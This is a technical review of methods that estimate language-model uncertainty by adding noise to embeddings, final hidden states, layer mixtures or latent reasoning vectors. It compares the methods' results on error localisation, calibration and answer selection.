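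The adversarial method is faster than random noise because it needs only one forward pass after the gradient is computed. On one NVIDIA GH200 processor, Llama-3.1-8B took 12.79 seconds on average to write a response. Scoring it then took 0.90 seconds with 20 draws of random noise, or 0.28 seconds with the adversarial method. The adversarial method's backward pass needed about 3 GB of extra memory.

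### Finding the first wrong step

Nobody can directly observe where a model is uncertain, so Wen and colleagues use the first wrong step in a flawed solution as a proxy. They exclude later errors because a model may derive those confidently from the first. Each sentence counts as a step, and its score is the highest score of any token in it.

The evaluation uses responses containing an error from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model has 300 such responses from MATH, a dataset of mathematics problems, and 300 from BIG-Bench Hard. GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, identified the first wrong step in each response. People checked 180 of these labels and agreed with 169 (93.9%). The test is whether the first wrong step is among the 10% of steps with the highest scores. Picking steps at random would succeed about 10% of the time.

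The table gives the success rates in percent. CCP and TokenSAR are probability-based scores that other researchers designed to detect false claims, and *TokUR* adds noise to the model's weights.

| Score | MATH, Llama | MATH, Qwen | MATH, Mistral | Logic, Llama | Logic, Qwen | Logic, Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low token probability | 19 | 21 | 16 | 21 | 27 | 15 |
| Token entropy | 20 | 23 | 14 | 18 | 25 | 13 |
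| CCP | 20 | 31 | 21 | 27 | 30 | 20 |
| TokenSAR | 20 | 26 | 19 | 29 | 30 | 22 |
| *TokUR* | 27 | 26 | 28 | 27 | 29 | 25 |
| Random noise | 40 | 33 | 31 | 33 | 38 | 28 |
| Adversarial noise | 45 | 35 | 34 | 42 | 40 | 35 |

The adversarial method did best in every column, but its lead over the best competing score ranges from 18 points for Llama on MATH to only 4 for Qwen on MATH. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly 6 points. When the cutoff rises to the top 20% of steps, the adversarial method finds the first error in 50% to 59% of responses, and its lead for Qwen shrinks to 2 points on MATH (52% against 50% for CCP) and 3 points on logic (57% against 54%).

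An earlier version of the paper gives another reason to doubt that the advantage holds for every model. It includes larger models and evaluates each score by its three highest values in a response. On average over five sets of mathematics problems, random noise found 43% of Llama-3.1-70B's errors and low token probability found 32%. For Qwen-2.5-14B, random noise found 26% and low token probability found 29%, while the adversarial method only tied with entropy, at 34%. All the scores did about equally well on mathematics errors where the model had misread or ignored information, while random noise was consistently strong on faulty deductions and calculations.

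Taking the highest token score in each sentence works well for errors that depend on one word, like "left". Averaging over the sentence dilutes that word's score, and for low token probability it cut the success rates to between 10% and 20%. *GUT* (2026), which also measures uncertainty step by step, objects to averaging over a whole step for the same reason and averages over short windows of neighbouring tokens instead. However, the maximum tends to be higher in long sentences because they contain more tokens. If long sentences are also more likely to contain errors, the maximum would find some errors just by favouring long sentences. This can't easily explain why noise does better than low token probability and entropy, since the table uses the maximum for those too, but ranking the sentences by length would show how much of the 45% is due to noise.

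Entropy's poor performance is compatible with *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), which found that wrong segments of reasoning have clearly higher average entropy than valid ones (p < 0.001). In that experiment, entropy rose when the reasoning first failed and stayed higher in the invalid segments that followed, so it can distinguish bad reasoning from good without showing where the error began. A difference between averages can also be highly significant even when the two groups overlap heavily.

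Wen and colleagues repeated the test on GPQA with stronger models, gpt-oss-20b and a Qwen3.5 model, whose responses are about 2,000 tokens long. The adversarial method found 32% and 36% of the first errors in the top 10% of steps, compared with 23% and 30% for CCP. Random noise, at 26% and 29%, was no better than CCP overall. With only 100 responses per model, the margin of error is about 9 points, so even the adversarial method's lead is uncertain. GPQA also requires more factual knowledge, and these scores are worse at finding factual errors than reasoning errors.

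The method also misses some plain reasoning errors. In one missed case, Qwen correctly worked out that a tractor was the second-oldest of five vehicles but then listed it as the second-newest.

### Correct steps that could have gone wrong

If the scores measure uncertainty and not just error, they should also be high for steps that the model got right by luck. In one algebra problem, one of the tested models had to simplify −4 − 2x/7 − 6/7. It correctly wrote −2x/7 − 34/7, and the token "34" got a high score. When the model rewrote that step ten times, it put 32 in place of 34 five times and 38 once, so it was more likely to get the step wrong than right.

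Wen and colleagues call this a fragile correct step. They define its risk as the chance that a new sentence written in its place contains an error, given that everything before it is correct. To test whether noise finds such steps, they took 100 responses in which every step was correct but the model's answers to the same question had at most 70% agreement. They regenerated each flagged step ten times, had GPT-5.6 check the results, and recorded the highest risk among the flagged steps.

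With the top 10% of steps flagged, the average highest risk for Llama on MATH was 31% with adversarial noise, 27% with random noise, 23% with *TokUR* and 22% with low token probability. For Qwen on MATH, the corresponding figures were 22%, 21%, 14% and 14%. The methods ranked similarly on logic problems. With the top 20% flagged, random noise tied with *TokUR* for Llama on MATH and fell slightly behind it on logic.

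These percentages overstate how risky the flagged steps are, because each is the highest of several rough estimates. If three steps each had a true risk of 10%, and each risk were estimated from ten attempts, the highest estimate would average about 18%. The comparison between methods is more reliable than the percentages, because every method flags the same share of steps.

There is a more direct test, but it takes a lot of compute. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) samples new continuations from each token of an answer and looks for "forking tokens", where a different choice leads to a different outcome. Its follow-up, *Forking Fast* (2026), uses a statistical model to reduce the number of samples. It describes the distribution of outcomes as stable over long stretches and then changing sharply, sometimes after a single token. This supports the idea that uncertainty in a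 solution is concentrated in a few places, which any method of locating it has to assume. It does not establish whether the tokens that are sensitive to noise are also the ones where outcomes fork. Wen and colleagues considered regeneration from every token too computationally demanding and did not include it among their baselines.

### Using the scores to revise an answer

Wen and colleagues designed the scores to rank the steps within one response, so a high score doesn't give the probability that a step is wrong. They warn that scores may not be comparable between responses or questions. A ranking also has a top 10% even when every step is sound. The researchers therefore suggest first deciding whether a response is doubtful, for example by sampling several answers and checking whether they agree, and only then using noise to choose which steps to inspect.

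An older finding partly supports inspecting selected steps. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) showed that models of the time were poor at locating mistakes in their own reasoning, but did better on five reasoning tasks once told where the mistake was. *MedEvo* (2026) applies this to medical reasoning. It uses token entropy to propose which part of a wrong solution to examine. High entropy doesn't establish that this part contains the error, so an auditor locates the actual error before the solution is regenerated from that point.

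Wen and colleagues simulate the inspection with GPT-5.6, which reads each flagged step with the text before it and decides whether the step introduces a new error. If so, it explains the error and suggests a correction, and the original model then revises its answer. The results below are percentages of correct answers on 100 questions per subject, with GPT-5.6 inspecting the top 10% of steps. "Voting" means taking the most common of several sampled answers, without inspection.

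| Method | Precalculus, Llama | Precalculus, Qwen | Counting and probability, Llama | Counting and probability, Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One answer | 33 | 63 | 46 | 79 |
| Voting | 43 | 69 | 57 | 82 |
| Low token probability | 43 | 71 | 60 | 85 |
| *TokUR* | 46 | 75 | 65 | 86 |
| Random noise | 47 | 75 | 66 | 87 |
| Adversarial noise | 51 | 78 | 70 | 88 |

GPT-5.6 is much stronger than the models it helps, so the gain over voting mainly shows that its corrections are useful. Comparing rows that use the same inspector shows how much choosing steps by noise helps. Adversarial noise beats low token probability by 3 to 10 points and *TokUR* by 2 to 5. With 100 questions, each point is a single question, and most of these gaps could be due to chance. Still, adversarial noise leads in every comparison at this cutoff, including on the logic problems, where voting already gets more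 than 90% right. When GPT-5.6 inspects 20% of the steps, adversarial noise ties with low token probability in two cases, both for Llama, at 54% on precalculus and 97% on the logic problems. Wen and colleagues did not report a run in which GPT-5.6 inspected randomly chosen steps, so the results don't show how much any of these methods improves on random choice.

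## Can uncertainty be read from perturbed final states without generating again?

Wen and colleagues leave the written answer unchanged, but every noisy pass still runs the whole network. Adding noise only to the final hidden states takes less computation, because the model then repeats only its last step, multiplying those states by an output matrix to get the logits. In Llama-3.1-8B, this matrix has one row of 4,096 numbers for each of 128,256 tokens. That is about 7% of the model's parameters, so recomputing the logits takes roughly 7% of the arithmetic of a full pass.

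A method can also use the hidden states without perturbing them. *Trust in One Round* (2026), for example, derives a confidence score from the sequence of hidden states the model produces while writing one answer.

### Pushing the final state until the token changes

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, call their method CCPS. For each token in a finished answer, it pushes the final hidden state in the direction that lowers the token's probability fastest. If H(0) is the state that produced the token t, the method computes a gradient J, scales it to length 1, and takes five steps along it:

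J = gradient of −log p(t) with respect to H(0)

H(s) = H(0) + ε(s) · J/‖J‖, with ε(s) = 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20

This gradient is cheap because it doesn't pass through any of the layers. If the logits are simply the output matrix times the state, then

J = μ − w(t), where μ = Σ p(i) w(i)

Here w(i) is the output vector of token i (its row in the output matrix), and μ is the average of these vectors weighted by the tokens' probabilities. Each step therefore moves the state away from the chosen token's output vector and towards those of its likely competitors.

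Suppose there are only two candidates, A and B, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and their output vectors are 0.25 apart. A's log-odds start at log 9, about 2.2, and fall by 0.25 for each unit of movement. A is still narrowly ahead after the step of 8, with log-odds of 0.2, but B is ahead at 12.

The method records 75 numbers for each token. Twelve describe the undisturbed state, including the token's probability, the entropy, and the gap between the top two logits. Three describe the push as a whole: the length of J, the distance at which the top token changes, and the overall loss in log-probability. The other 60 are the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation, over the five steps, of 15 quantities such as the entropy and the divergence from the original distribution. Four of these 60 are nearly useless because they summarise how far the state has moved, which is 4, 8, 12, 16 and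 20 at the five steps for practically every token.

A small classifier turns these features into a probability that the answer is right. It has 9,542 parameters for multiple-choice answers, which consist of one letter, and about 22,000 for open-ended answers, where it reads the features of all the tokens in order. Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained it separately for each language model, on about 18,600 of that model's answers in each format. The questions came from 16 public datasets. They labeled multiple-choice answers right or wrong by checking the letter, and used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to label the open-ended ones.

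They tested the classifier on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and on the harder MMLU-Pro. Because CCPS outputs a probability, they could measure its calibration as well as its AUROC. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers sorted by confidence, weighted by group size. For example, a group with 80% confidence and 70% accuracy has a gap of 10 points.

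CCPS had the lowest calibration error in all twelve combinations of model and test. On MMLU-Pro, its error was between 4.2% and 4.6%, while the best baseline for each model had an error between 16.6% and 23.6%. This is impressive because the models were much less accurate on MMLU-Pro than on the training questions. For example, Llama-3.1-8B got 68% of the multiple-choice training questions right but 34% of MMLU-Pro.

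The AUROC results are less uniform. Each cell below gives the best of nine baselines, then CCPS.

| Model | MMLU, multiple choice | MMLU-Pro, multiple choice | MMLU, open-ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.1, 77.1 | 63.6, 67.9 | 70.9, 69.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65.3, 81.6 | 68.0, 74.0 | 69.3, 66.6 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 78.2, 83.3 | 60.1, 77.2 | 68.2, 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.2, 82.8 | 70.3, 77.8 | 62.3, 66.4 |

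CCPS gains about 9 points on average on each multiple-choice test but less than 1 point on open-ended answers, where it does worse than a fine-tuned baseline for two of the four models.

The baselines make it hard to tell how much of this comes from the perturbation. None is simply the probability of the chosen answer, the obvious first baseline for one-letter answers, and none resamples answers. Three are classifiers that read the model's hidden states directly, and they scored about 50% on every test, no better than guessing. That is suspiciously low for classifiers trained on thousands of labelled answers. Khanmohammadi and colleagues gave every method similar training settings, which may not have suited these classifiers.

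In their analysis of which features the classifier relies on, the undisturbed entropy was consistently important, but so were several features that depend on the perturbation, including the distance at which the top token changes. This shows that the classifier uses the perturbation features but doesn't establish whether it needs them. Training the same classifier on only the twelve undisturbed features would test this more directly.

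### How far can the state move?

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, a different team from Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, summarise the stability of a prediction in one number that needs no classifier. Their token constraint bound, δ_TCB, estimates how far the final state can move in any direction before the probabilities change by more than a tolerance ε:

δ_TCB = ε / √( Σ p(i)² ‖w(i) − μ‖² )

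The probability of token i has the gradient p(i)(w(i) − μ), so the denominator combines the sensitivities of all the tokens' probabilities. CCPS uses the same vector w(i) − μ with the sign reversed. The formula requires only the current probabilities and the output matrix, so the method doesn't perturb any state.

With two tokens whose output vectors are a distance D apart, the formula reduces to

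δ_TCB = ε / ( √2 · p(1 − p) · D )

Setting ε to 1, as Liu, Wang and colleagues do, gives these values:

| Probability of the top token | D | δ_TCB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 7.9 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 3.9 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 71 |

The two middle rows show that the measure adds information to token probability. Both predictions have a probability of 0.9, but the output vectors are twice as far apart in one row. The same movement therefore changes the logits twice as much in that row, so the bound is half as large. If D were the same for every pair of tokens, δ_TCB would only be another way of writing the probability.

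At ε = 1, a disturbance smaller than δ_TCB can change the prediction, although the paper describes δ_TCB as the largest disturbance that a prediction can withstand. In the second row, B overtakes A once the state has moved 2.2 units, well below the supposed limit of 7.9. The formula assumes that probabilities keep changing at their initial rate, which is reasonable only for small movements. The choice of ε doesn't matter for comparing values, which is how Liu, Wang and colleagues use them.

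A bigger problem with using δ_TCB as a confidence score is that it can also be high when the model is very unsure. If 100 tokens are equally likely and each output vector is 0.5 from the average, the bound is 20, which is higher than for the 90% choice between two tokens. A small perturbation barely changes any of the 100 probabilities, but it can easily change which one is highest.

The paper's experiments with Llama-3.1-8B show this effect. Over 309 varied prompts, δ_TCB was higher when the model was less certain. Its correlation was 0.95 with the effective number of candidate tokens (1/Σ p(i)²) and −0.40 with the gap between the top two logits. Over 360 prompts chosen to produce confident predictions, the first correlation fell to 0.08 and the second rose to 0.62. The same δ_TCB value can therefore occur both when the model is nearly certain of the next token and when many tokens are plausible.

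Liu, Wang and colleagues test the measure mainly as a guide to writing prompts. Prompts they tuned for both δ_TCB and accuracy had a worst-case accuracy of 65% under small changes such as rewording, compared with 40% for prompts tuned for token probability. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 72% and 70%. This is some evidence that the measure captures a kind of robustness that token probability misses, though the result is about choosing prompts rather than detecting wrong answers.

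In one of their examples, the wrong answers were more stable than the right one. Felix earns $0.25 for each branch he trims and has earned $60 from 12 trees, and the model has to work out how many branches he trimmed per tree on average. With worked examples in the prompt, Llama gave the right answer, 20, and δ_TCB was 8.2. Adding the irrelevant fact that Felix works seven days a week made the answer wrong and raised δ_TCB to 47. Replacing the worked examples with an instruction to set up equations left the answer wrong and raised δ_TCB to about 49,000.

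Token probability would have been just as misleading in that last case. The gap between the top two logits was 11.29, for which the formula gives a bound of about 57,000 with two tokens and D = 1. The large value therefore mostly reflects a probability very close to 1. The measurement also comes just before the final number, when the mistake is already in the model's written reasoning and the model may only have to copy the result.

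### Mixing the states of the last layers

*Dual-Side Uncertainty Estimation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) starts from slightly earlier layers. It uses Qwen3-VL-8B, which reads pictures and text, to describe what a person intends, such as why someone posted a video or might buy two products together. As the model writes a single answer, the method saves the hidden states from the last five layers. It then does the following for each token.

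1. Draw five random weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, set so that every such combination is equally likely.
2. Mix the five saved states using these weights, and pass the mixture through the model's final normalisation and output matrix to get token probabilities.
3. Repeat with new weights until there are ten probability distributions.
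4. Average the ten distributions and take the entropy of the average.

In symbols, with h(k) for the saved states and w(k) for the weights,

h̃ = Σ w(k) h(k)

u = −Σ p̄(v) log p̄(v)

where p̄ is the average distribution and v runs over the vocabulary. A trained network then reads the sequence of u values for the whole answer and produces one score.

The entropy of the average, u, can be the same whether the mixtures disagree or all share a flat distribution. If all ten mixtures give two tokens 50% each, u is 0.69. It is also 0.69 if five mixtures are certain of one token and five are certain of the other. Kim and colleagues' score for silenced attention heads would be 0 in the first case and 0.69 in the second.

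Mixing also shifts the state systematically. Each of the five layers gets a weight of 0.2 on average, so a typical mixture averages all five, whereas the model's real prediction uses only the last. Even without randomness, equal weights would give different probabilities from the model's own.

Gao and colleagues justify the procedure with three assumptions, the first being that the mixed state nearly determines the next token. But the procedure draws the weights independently of that token, so once the preceding text is known, the mixture adds no information about the next token. The assumption can hold only where the next token is already almost certain, so it does little to justify the procedure for the uncertain tokens that matter here.

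The second assumption is that the five states are similar, which keeps every mixture close to all of them. For states of length 1 whose cosine similarity is at least 1 − c, the distance from a mixture to any of the five is at most √(2c). A similarity of 0.95 therefore allows a distance of up to 0.32, nearly a third of the state's length. The third assumption is that the output probabilities change smoothly enough for nearby states to give similar predictions. Gao and colleagues also prove that u settles to a fixed value as the number of draws grows. They do not claim that the mixtures represent other models that training could have produced.

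Their experiment includes a direct comparison with generating several answers, but the task is poorly suited to it. An answer counts as wrong if an automatic similarity score rates its wording as too far from a reference description, so a plausible intention that differs from the reference can count as an error. The table gives the AUROC when the picture and text belong together, and the time relative to generating one answer.

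| Score | Social media posts | Product pairs | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean token entropy | 57.8 | 51.4 | 1.0× |
| Semantic entropy | 49.6 | 52.5 | 6.0× |
| SelfCheckGPT (agreement among samples) | 50.9 | 53.8 | 6.0× |
| Layer mixing with trained network | 63.1 | 54.8 | 1.0× |

The test set for product pairs has 300 examples, which gives a margin of error of about 6 or 7 points, so 54.8% could be due to chance. The lead on social media posts is larger, but the network behind it was trained on labelled errors from the same task, whereas labels were used only to calibrate the other scores. When Gao and colleagues removed parts of the network and its training one at a time, AUROC fell by up to 4 points. They did not replace the mixing with ordinary token entropies, so the advantage could come entirely from the training.

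Their headline AUROC of 80.6% on social media posts mostly reflects how well the method detects mismatches between video and text. Half of the inputs in that test pair a video with the wrong text, and a separate detector for such mismatches reaches 79.0% alone. The layer-mixing score alone reaches 58.8%.

### What a late disturbance leaves untested

The three methods differ in what they need, and only one requires neither labels nor repeated calculation of the logits.

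| | CCPS | δ_TCB | Layer mixing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saved states per token | Final state | Final state | Last five layers |
| Gradient | Of the chosen token's log-probability | Built into the formula | None |
| Labelled answers | About 18,600 per format | None | Yes, for the trained network |
| Extra logit calculations per token | 5 | None | 10 |
| Result | Probability that the answer is right | Stability of one prediction | Score for a whole answer |

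All three take much less computation than regenerating an answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the five CCPS steps take about a third as much arithmetic as one pass over the answer, whereas regenerating ten answers takes ten full generations.

Perturbing only the final state saves computation because most of the network doesn't have to run again, but the test can then miss uncertainty in earlier layers. Suppose a model has to recall the birth year of an obscure chemist, and two years are almost tied in the middle layers. If the upper layers amplify the slightly stronger candidate, the final state may give that year's first digits a probability of 0.98. Noise in the middle layers could switch the answer to the other year, but a small perturbation to the final state would not change the answer.

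The same point follows from the chain rule. If g is the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the final state, and M is the matrix that describes how the final state responds to small changes in an earlier one, then the gradient with respect to the earlier state is Mᵀg. Wen and colleagues estimate the size of this product by adding noise to the embeddings, which are the earlier state in this case. Perturbing the final state measures only g, so two answers with identical final states get identical scores even if one depends on a much more fragile computation.

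Unlike noise in the embeddings, which can affect later positions in the answer, perturbing the final state at one position changes only the logits at that position. CCPS may therefore show that one word in a solution was easy to change, but not whether a different word would have led to a different result.

The original final state, the chosen token and the output matrix entirely determine the features that CCPS computes. The push therefore adds no new information about the answer and only puts the existing information into a form that a small classifier can use. This may be enough for many purposes. An AUROC of 77% to 83% on multiple-choice MMLU shows that the final state contains a good deal of information about whether an answer is right, wherever in the network that information arose.

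Khanmohammadi and colleagues suggest disturbing earlier layers as a next step, as do Liu, Wang and colleagues. That would test more of the computation, but every layer above the disturbance would have to run again for each draw. Starting a third of the way down from the top would take about a third of the computation of a full pass per draw, compared with 7% for the output matrix alone.

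## Can noise replace token sampling in models that reason in continuous vectors?

A latent reasoning model reasons in vectors instead of written words, so it has no tokens to sample until it starts writing the answer. Adding noise can make its reasoning vary between runs, and several teams have used this to find more correct answers. There is much less evidence that disagreement between the noisy runs shows which answers are wrong.

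### Why every run is the same

COCONUT, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, reads a question, takes the last hidden state and feeds it back in as the next input embedding. After a fixed number of such steps, usually six, it switches to text and writes the answer. CODI works in a similar way, but learns its vectors by matching the hidden states of a model that reasons in words. For a question x, each step is

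h(t+1) = f(x, h(1), …, h(t))

The function f is deterministic and produces a single vector at each step, so the model can't sample its reasoning the way a model that reasons in text can, by drawing each token from a probability distribution. It can still sample the words of its final answer, but every sample follows from the same reasoning.

Jung (2026), in *Dropout-GRPO*, ran into this problem with a training method that learns by comparing several attempts at the same question. COCONUT's 32 attempts were identical, so there was nothing to compare, and its accuracy on GSM8K stayed at 27.29%. With dropout on, the attempts differed and training raised accuracy to 29.01%. Both figures are well below the 62.47% that Qwen2.5-1.5B, the ordinary model Jung converted to latent reasoning, gets on the same problems.

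### Dropout and Gaussian noise

You, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models*, compared two sources of randomness. The first is dropout after the MLP block in every layer, at a rate p. The second adds Gaussian noise to the vector at each latent step:

h*(t) = h(t) + ε(t), with ε(t) drawn from N(0, σ²I)

The model computes its next step from the noisy vectors. The paper labels the first source epistemic and the second aleatoric.

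Both procedures draw new randomness at every step. Jung instead keeps one dropout mask for the whole path, so each path comes from a single altered model. Liu and colleagues similarly keep one noise vector for a whole answer.

The main experiments used COCONUT and CODI, both built on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, and CoLaR, built on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The questions came from GSM8K, a harder version of it with larger numbers, and MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems. The experiments measured coverage, also called pass@N, which is the share of questions for which at least one of N paths reaches the right answer.

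You, Li and colleagues tuned p and σ for the highest coverage with 64 paths. The GPT-2 models did best with p between 0.1 and 0.3 and σ between 0.5 and 0.7, while the Llama models needed values between 0.01 and 0.03 for both. Dropout had higher coverage than Gaussian noise at almost every number of paths. COCONUT and CODI had nearly equal coverage with 64 paths, although CODI was clearly better with one.

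Coverage rose with N in every case, as it had to, because an extra path can add a right answer but can't remove one. The size of the rise is more informative and varies a lot. These are the results with dropout for two larger models, in percent.

| Model | Questions | One path, no dropout | 8 paths | 16 paths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latent-SFT (1B) | GSM8K | 44.5 | 58.5 | 64.9 |
| Latent-SFT (1B) | MultiArith | 93.4 | 96.2 | 96.7 |
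| Render-of-Thought (4B) | GSM8K | 37.5 | 39.4 | 39.7 |
| Render-of-Thought (4B) | MATH500 | 20.3 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

Using sixteen paths raised Render-of-Thought's coverage by only about 2 points. Either dropout rarely changed its answers, or the new answers were also wrong. Coverage is the same in both cases, but a consistency score would be low in the first and high in the second.

The team also measured diversity, the average cosine dissimilarity between the vectors of different paths at the same step. Coverage peaked at moderate diversity. When they raised the randomness further, coverage fell sharply with dropout but held up with Gaussian noise. They based their explanation on two-dimensional plots of the vectors for one easy and one hard question. Dropout moved the paths away from the original path in a common direction, which could help when the right answer was far away, while Gaussian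 noise scattered them around the original. Two questions are weak evidence for a general rule, and such plots distort distances.

### Picking a path

Coverage is an upper limit that a user can't reach without already knowing the answer. If each of 64 paths independently had a 5% chance of being right, at least one would be right 96% of the time, but the user would still have to identify which one.

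The simplest way to choose an answer is a majority vote. You, Li and colleagues also trained a reward model, a copy of COCONUT that scores each latent step instead of generating the next one. To label a step for training, they completed the solution from that step 128 times with random variation and counted how often the answer was right. They used the scores either to pick the path with the highest total or to drop low-scoring paths during the search.

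The gains were small. With eight paths on GSM8K, selecting answers with the reward model gave 35.4% accuracy, and majority voting gave 33.6%. COCONUT's ordinary path gets 34.0% in one of the paper's comparisons and 32.4% in another, so voting gained little or nothing. With four paths, COCONUT's coverage is 46.7%, compared with 50.7% for the same GPT-2 model reasoning in words. The paper reports that COCONUT with extra paths outperforms the written-reasoning model, but it compares COCONUT's coverage with that model's ordinary accuracy (42.9%). When the reward model has to choose among COCONUT's four paths, accuracy is 34.5%.

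Wang, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning*, found the same gap with their own copy of COCONUT. With 32 dropout paths, coverage was 44.4% and majority voting got 32.2%, against 31.1% for a single dropout path. Repeated errors seem to explain the gap. An average question had about 22 wrong answers among the 32, and about 16 of those were the same wrong answer. This repetition hurts voting and would also make a consistency score less reliable, because a wrong answer that most paths repeat looks certain.

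### Learning the noise

Fixed noise has the same strength whatever the model is working on. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *GTS*, replace it with a small trained network, the Gaussian Thought Sampler. At each latent step it reads the hidden state h and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every coordinate. The model then adds a random draw from that distribution:

h* = h + μ(h) + σ(h) × ε, with ε drawn from N(0, I)

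The sampler adds less than 2% more parameters, and the reasoning model doesn't change. Reinforcement learning on 20,000 problems rewards draws that lead to right answers, with a smaller bonus when right answers are given with high confidence and wrong ones are not.

The team compared GTS with Gaussian noise at σ = 1 and with dropout at 0.1 and 0.5, on COCONUT and a Llama-based version of CODI. GTS had the highest coverage at moderate and large numbers of paths. By 128 paths, its coverage had risen from about 35% to 55% on COCONUT and from about 48% to 58% on CODI.

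With only two paths, both GTS and fixed Gaussian noise could do slightly worse than a single path without noise, because both paths are noisy and noise can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Wang, Bai and colleagues suggest using weaker noise when there are few paths. Keeping the noise-free path as one of the two would be simpler, and coverage could then never fall below that of the single path.

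To test whether the noise was useful or only disruptive, they measured the log-odds of the right answer's first token after each of 32 noisy paths and subtracted the log-odds after the ordinary path. The table gives the largest of these 32 gains, averaged over questions, and the shift, which is how far the noise moved the answer probabilities in any direction.

| Noise | COCONUT gain | COCONUT shift | CODI gain | CODI shift |
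| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dropout, 0.1 | 1.09 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Dropout, 0.5 | −0.87 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| GTS | 1.84 | 0.11 | 1.15 | 0.10 |

On COCONUT, a gain of 1.09 corresponds to roughly tripling the odds. Dropout at 0.5 changed the probabilities more than five times as much, but on average even its best path made the right answer less likely. On CODI, the two dropout rates had similar gains, although the higher rate still gave lower coverage. Fixed Gaussian noise often produced more distinct answers than GTS without covering more questions.

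The comparison with Gaussian noise is probably too favourable to GTS, because it fixes σ at 1 and a tuned σ would have been a stronger baseline. You, Li and colleagues recommend lower values for GPT-2 models and much lower values for Llama models, although the Llama figures don't transfer directly because the noise enters CODI at a different point here.

### Finding a right answer and detecting a wrong one

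All of these experiments test whether one of many paths is right, or how to pick the right one. A consistency score instead requires paths that disagree more when the model's answer is wrong.

Noise can be useful for estimating uncertainty but useless for raising coverage, or the reverse. Suppose noise never changes a right answer but turns every wrong answer into various other wrong ones. Coverage is then no higher than ordinary accuracy, but answer entropy separates right from wrong perfectly, with an AUROC of 100%. If noise instead produces ten different answers to every question, one of them right, coverage is 100%, but every question has the same entropy, so the AUROC is 50%.

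Wang, Bai and colleagues describe their task as search, not as estimating uncertainty. Their sampler may be poorly suited to computing a consistency score, because its mean μ(h) shifts every path for a question in the same direction at the first step, and its training rewards right answers whether or not the spread of answers reflects the model's uncertainty.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, show the two aims coming apart on CODI. They trained a small network, the reader, to look at the latent vectors and predict whether the model would get the answer right if it continued under noise. They write the true chance of success from a state z, on a problem x, as

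V(z) = μ(x) + ν(z)

Here μ(x) is the average for the problem (unrelated to the mean in GTS), and ν(z) is how much better or worse this particular path is than that average. μ(x) is enough to tell hard problems from easy ones, but choosing between paths for the same problem requires ν(z).

Readers of this kind were good at telling problems apart, with an AUROC between 82% and 86%, but bad at ranking different paths of one problem. Their scores for those paths had a rank correlation of only about 0.1 with the paths' actual chances of reaching a right answer. None of the 90 search set-ups the team tried on 300 problems beat the ordinary path, which got 42.3% right. The best set-up was 0.9 points worse, even though at least one of 16 noisy paths reached a right answer on 53.3% of the problems.

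This may also explain the much more hopeful result in *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025), which reports that a classifier can tell from the latent vectors whether the reasoning is correct. If a test mixes easy and hard problems, a classifier can do well by recognising the hard ones. That is fine for detecting errors, but it doesn't help to choose between reasoning paths for the same problem.

### Does disagreement predict errors?

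The closest direct test is *NoisyCoconut* (Jerge and Evans, 2026). Jerge and Evans fed the hidden states of five ordinary language models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, back in as inputs for up to eight steps, as COCONUT does, but without training the models to do so. They added noise to the first hidden state, with a length 20% of the state's own, and generated five answers to each question. They used 1,000 questions each from GSM8K, a GSM8K variant, and MMLU.

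Answers were more accurate when more of the five agreed. When only two or three agreed, the agreed answer was typically wrong 40% to 70% of the time. When all five agreed, it was generally wrong less than 15% of the time. On GSM8K, a distilled DeepSeek model was 62.0% accurate on all questions and 95.2% accurate on those with unanimous answers. But only 31.4% of questions had unanimous answers, so a system that answered only those would leave unanswered at least half of the questions that the model ordinarily gets right.

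These results don't show whether noise predicts errors better than five token-sampled answers would, because the main comparison is with a single greedy answer. The models also weren't trained to reason in vectors. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, produced degenerate text until Jerge and Evans fed back the first layer's hidden state instead of the last layer's. They list testing models trained for latent reasoning as a next step.

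Wang, Vu and colleagues mixed Gaussian noise into COCONUT's latent vectors and checked whether the majority answer among five paths changed. With 20% noise, the majority answer stayed the same for 76% of questions, and coverage fell only slightly, from 39.2% to 38.7%. They did not report whether the answers that changed were more often wrong, as they would need to be for a consistency score to work. Dropout was also on, so some majority answers could have changed without the added noise.

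None of these studies reports an AUROC for disagreement between noisy paths in a model trained for latent reasoning, though the test would be simple.

1. Run COCONUT or CODI once on each question without noise, and label this answer right or wrong.
2. Run ten or more noisy paths with greedy decoding for the final answer, at a noise scale chosen on other questions.
3. Compute the answer entropy, or the simpler score in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), which is 1 minus the share of the most common answer.
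4. Compute the AUROC of that score against the labels from the first step.

GSM8K's 1,319 test questions would be enough to measure the AUROC to within about 3 points. Wang, Zhou and colleagues already have most of the data, because they ran 16 noisy continuations from each clean state. They labeled each state with the share of the 16 answers that were right, which requires knowing the correct answer, but the entropy of the same 16 answers can be computed without it.

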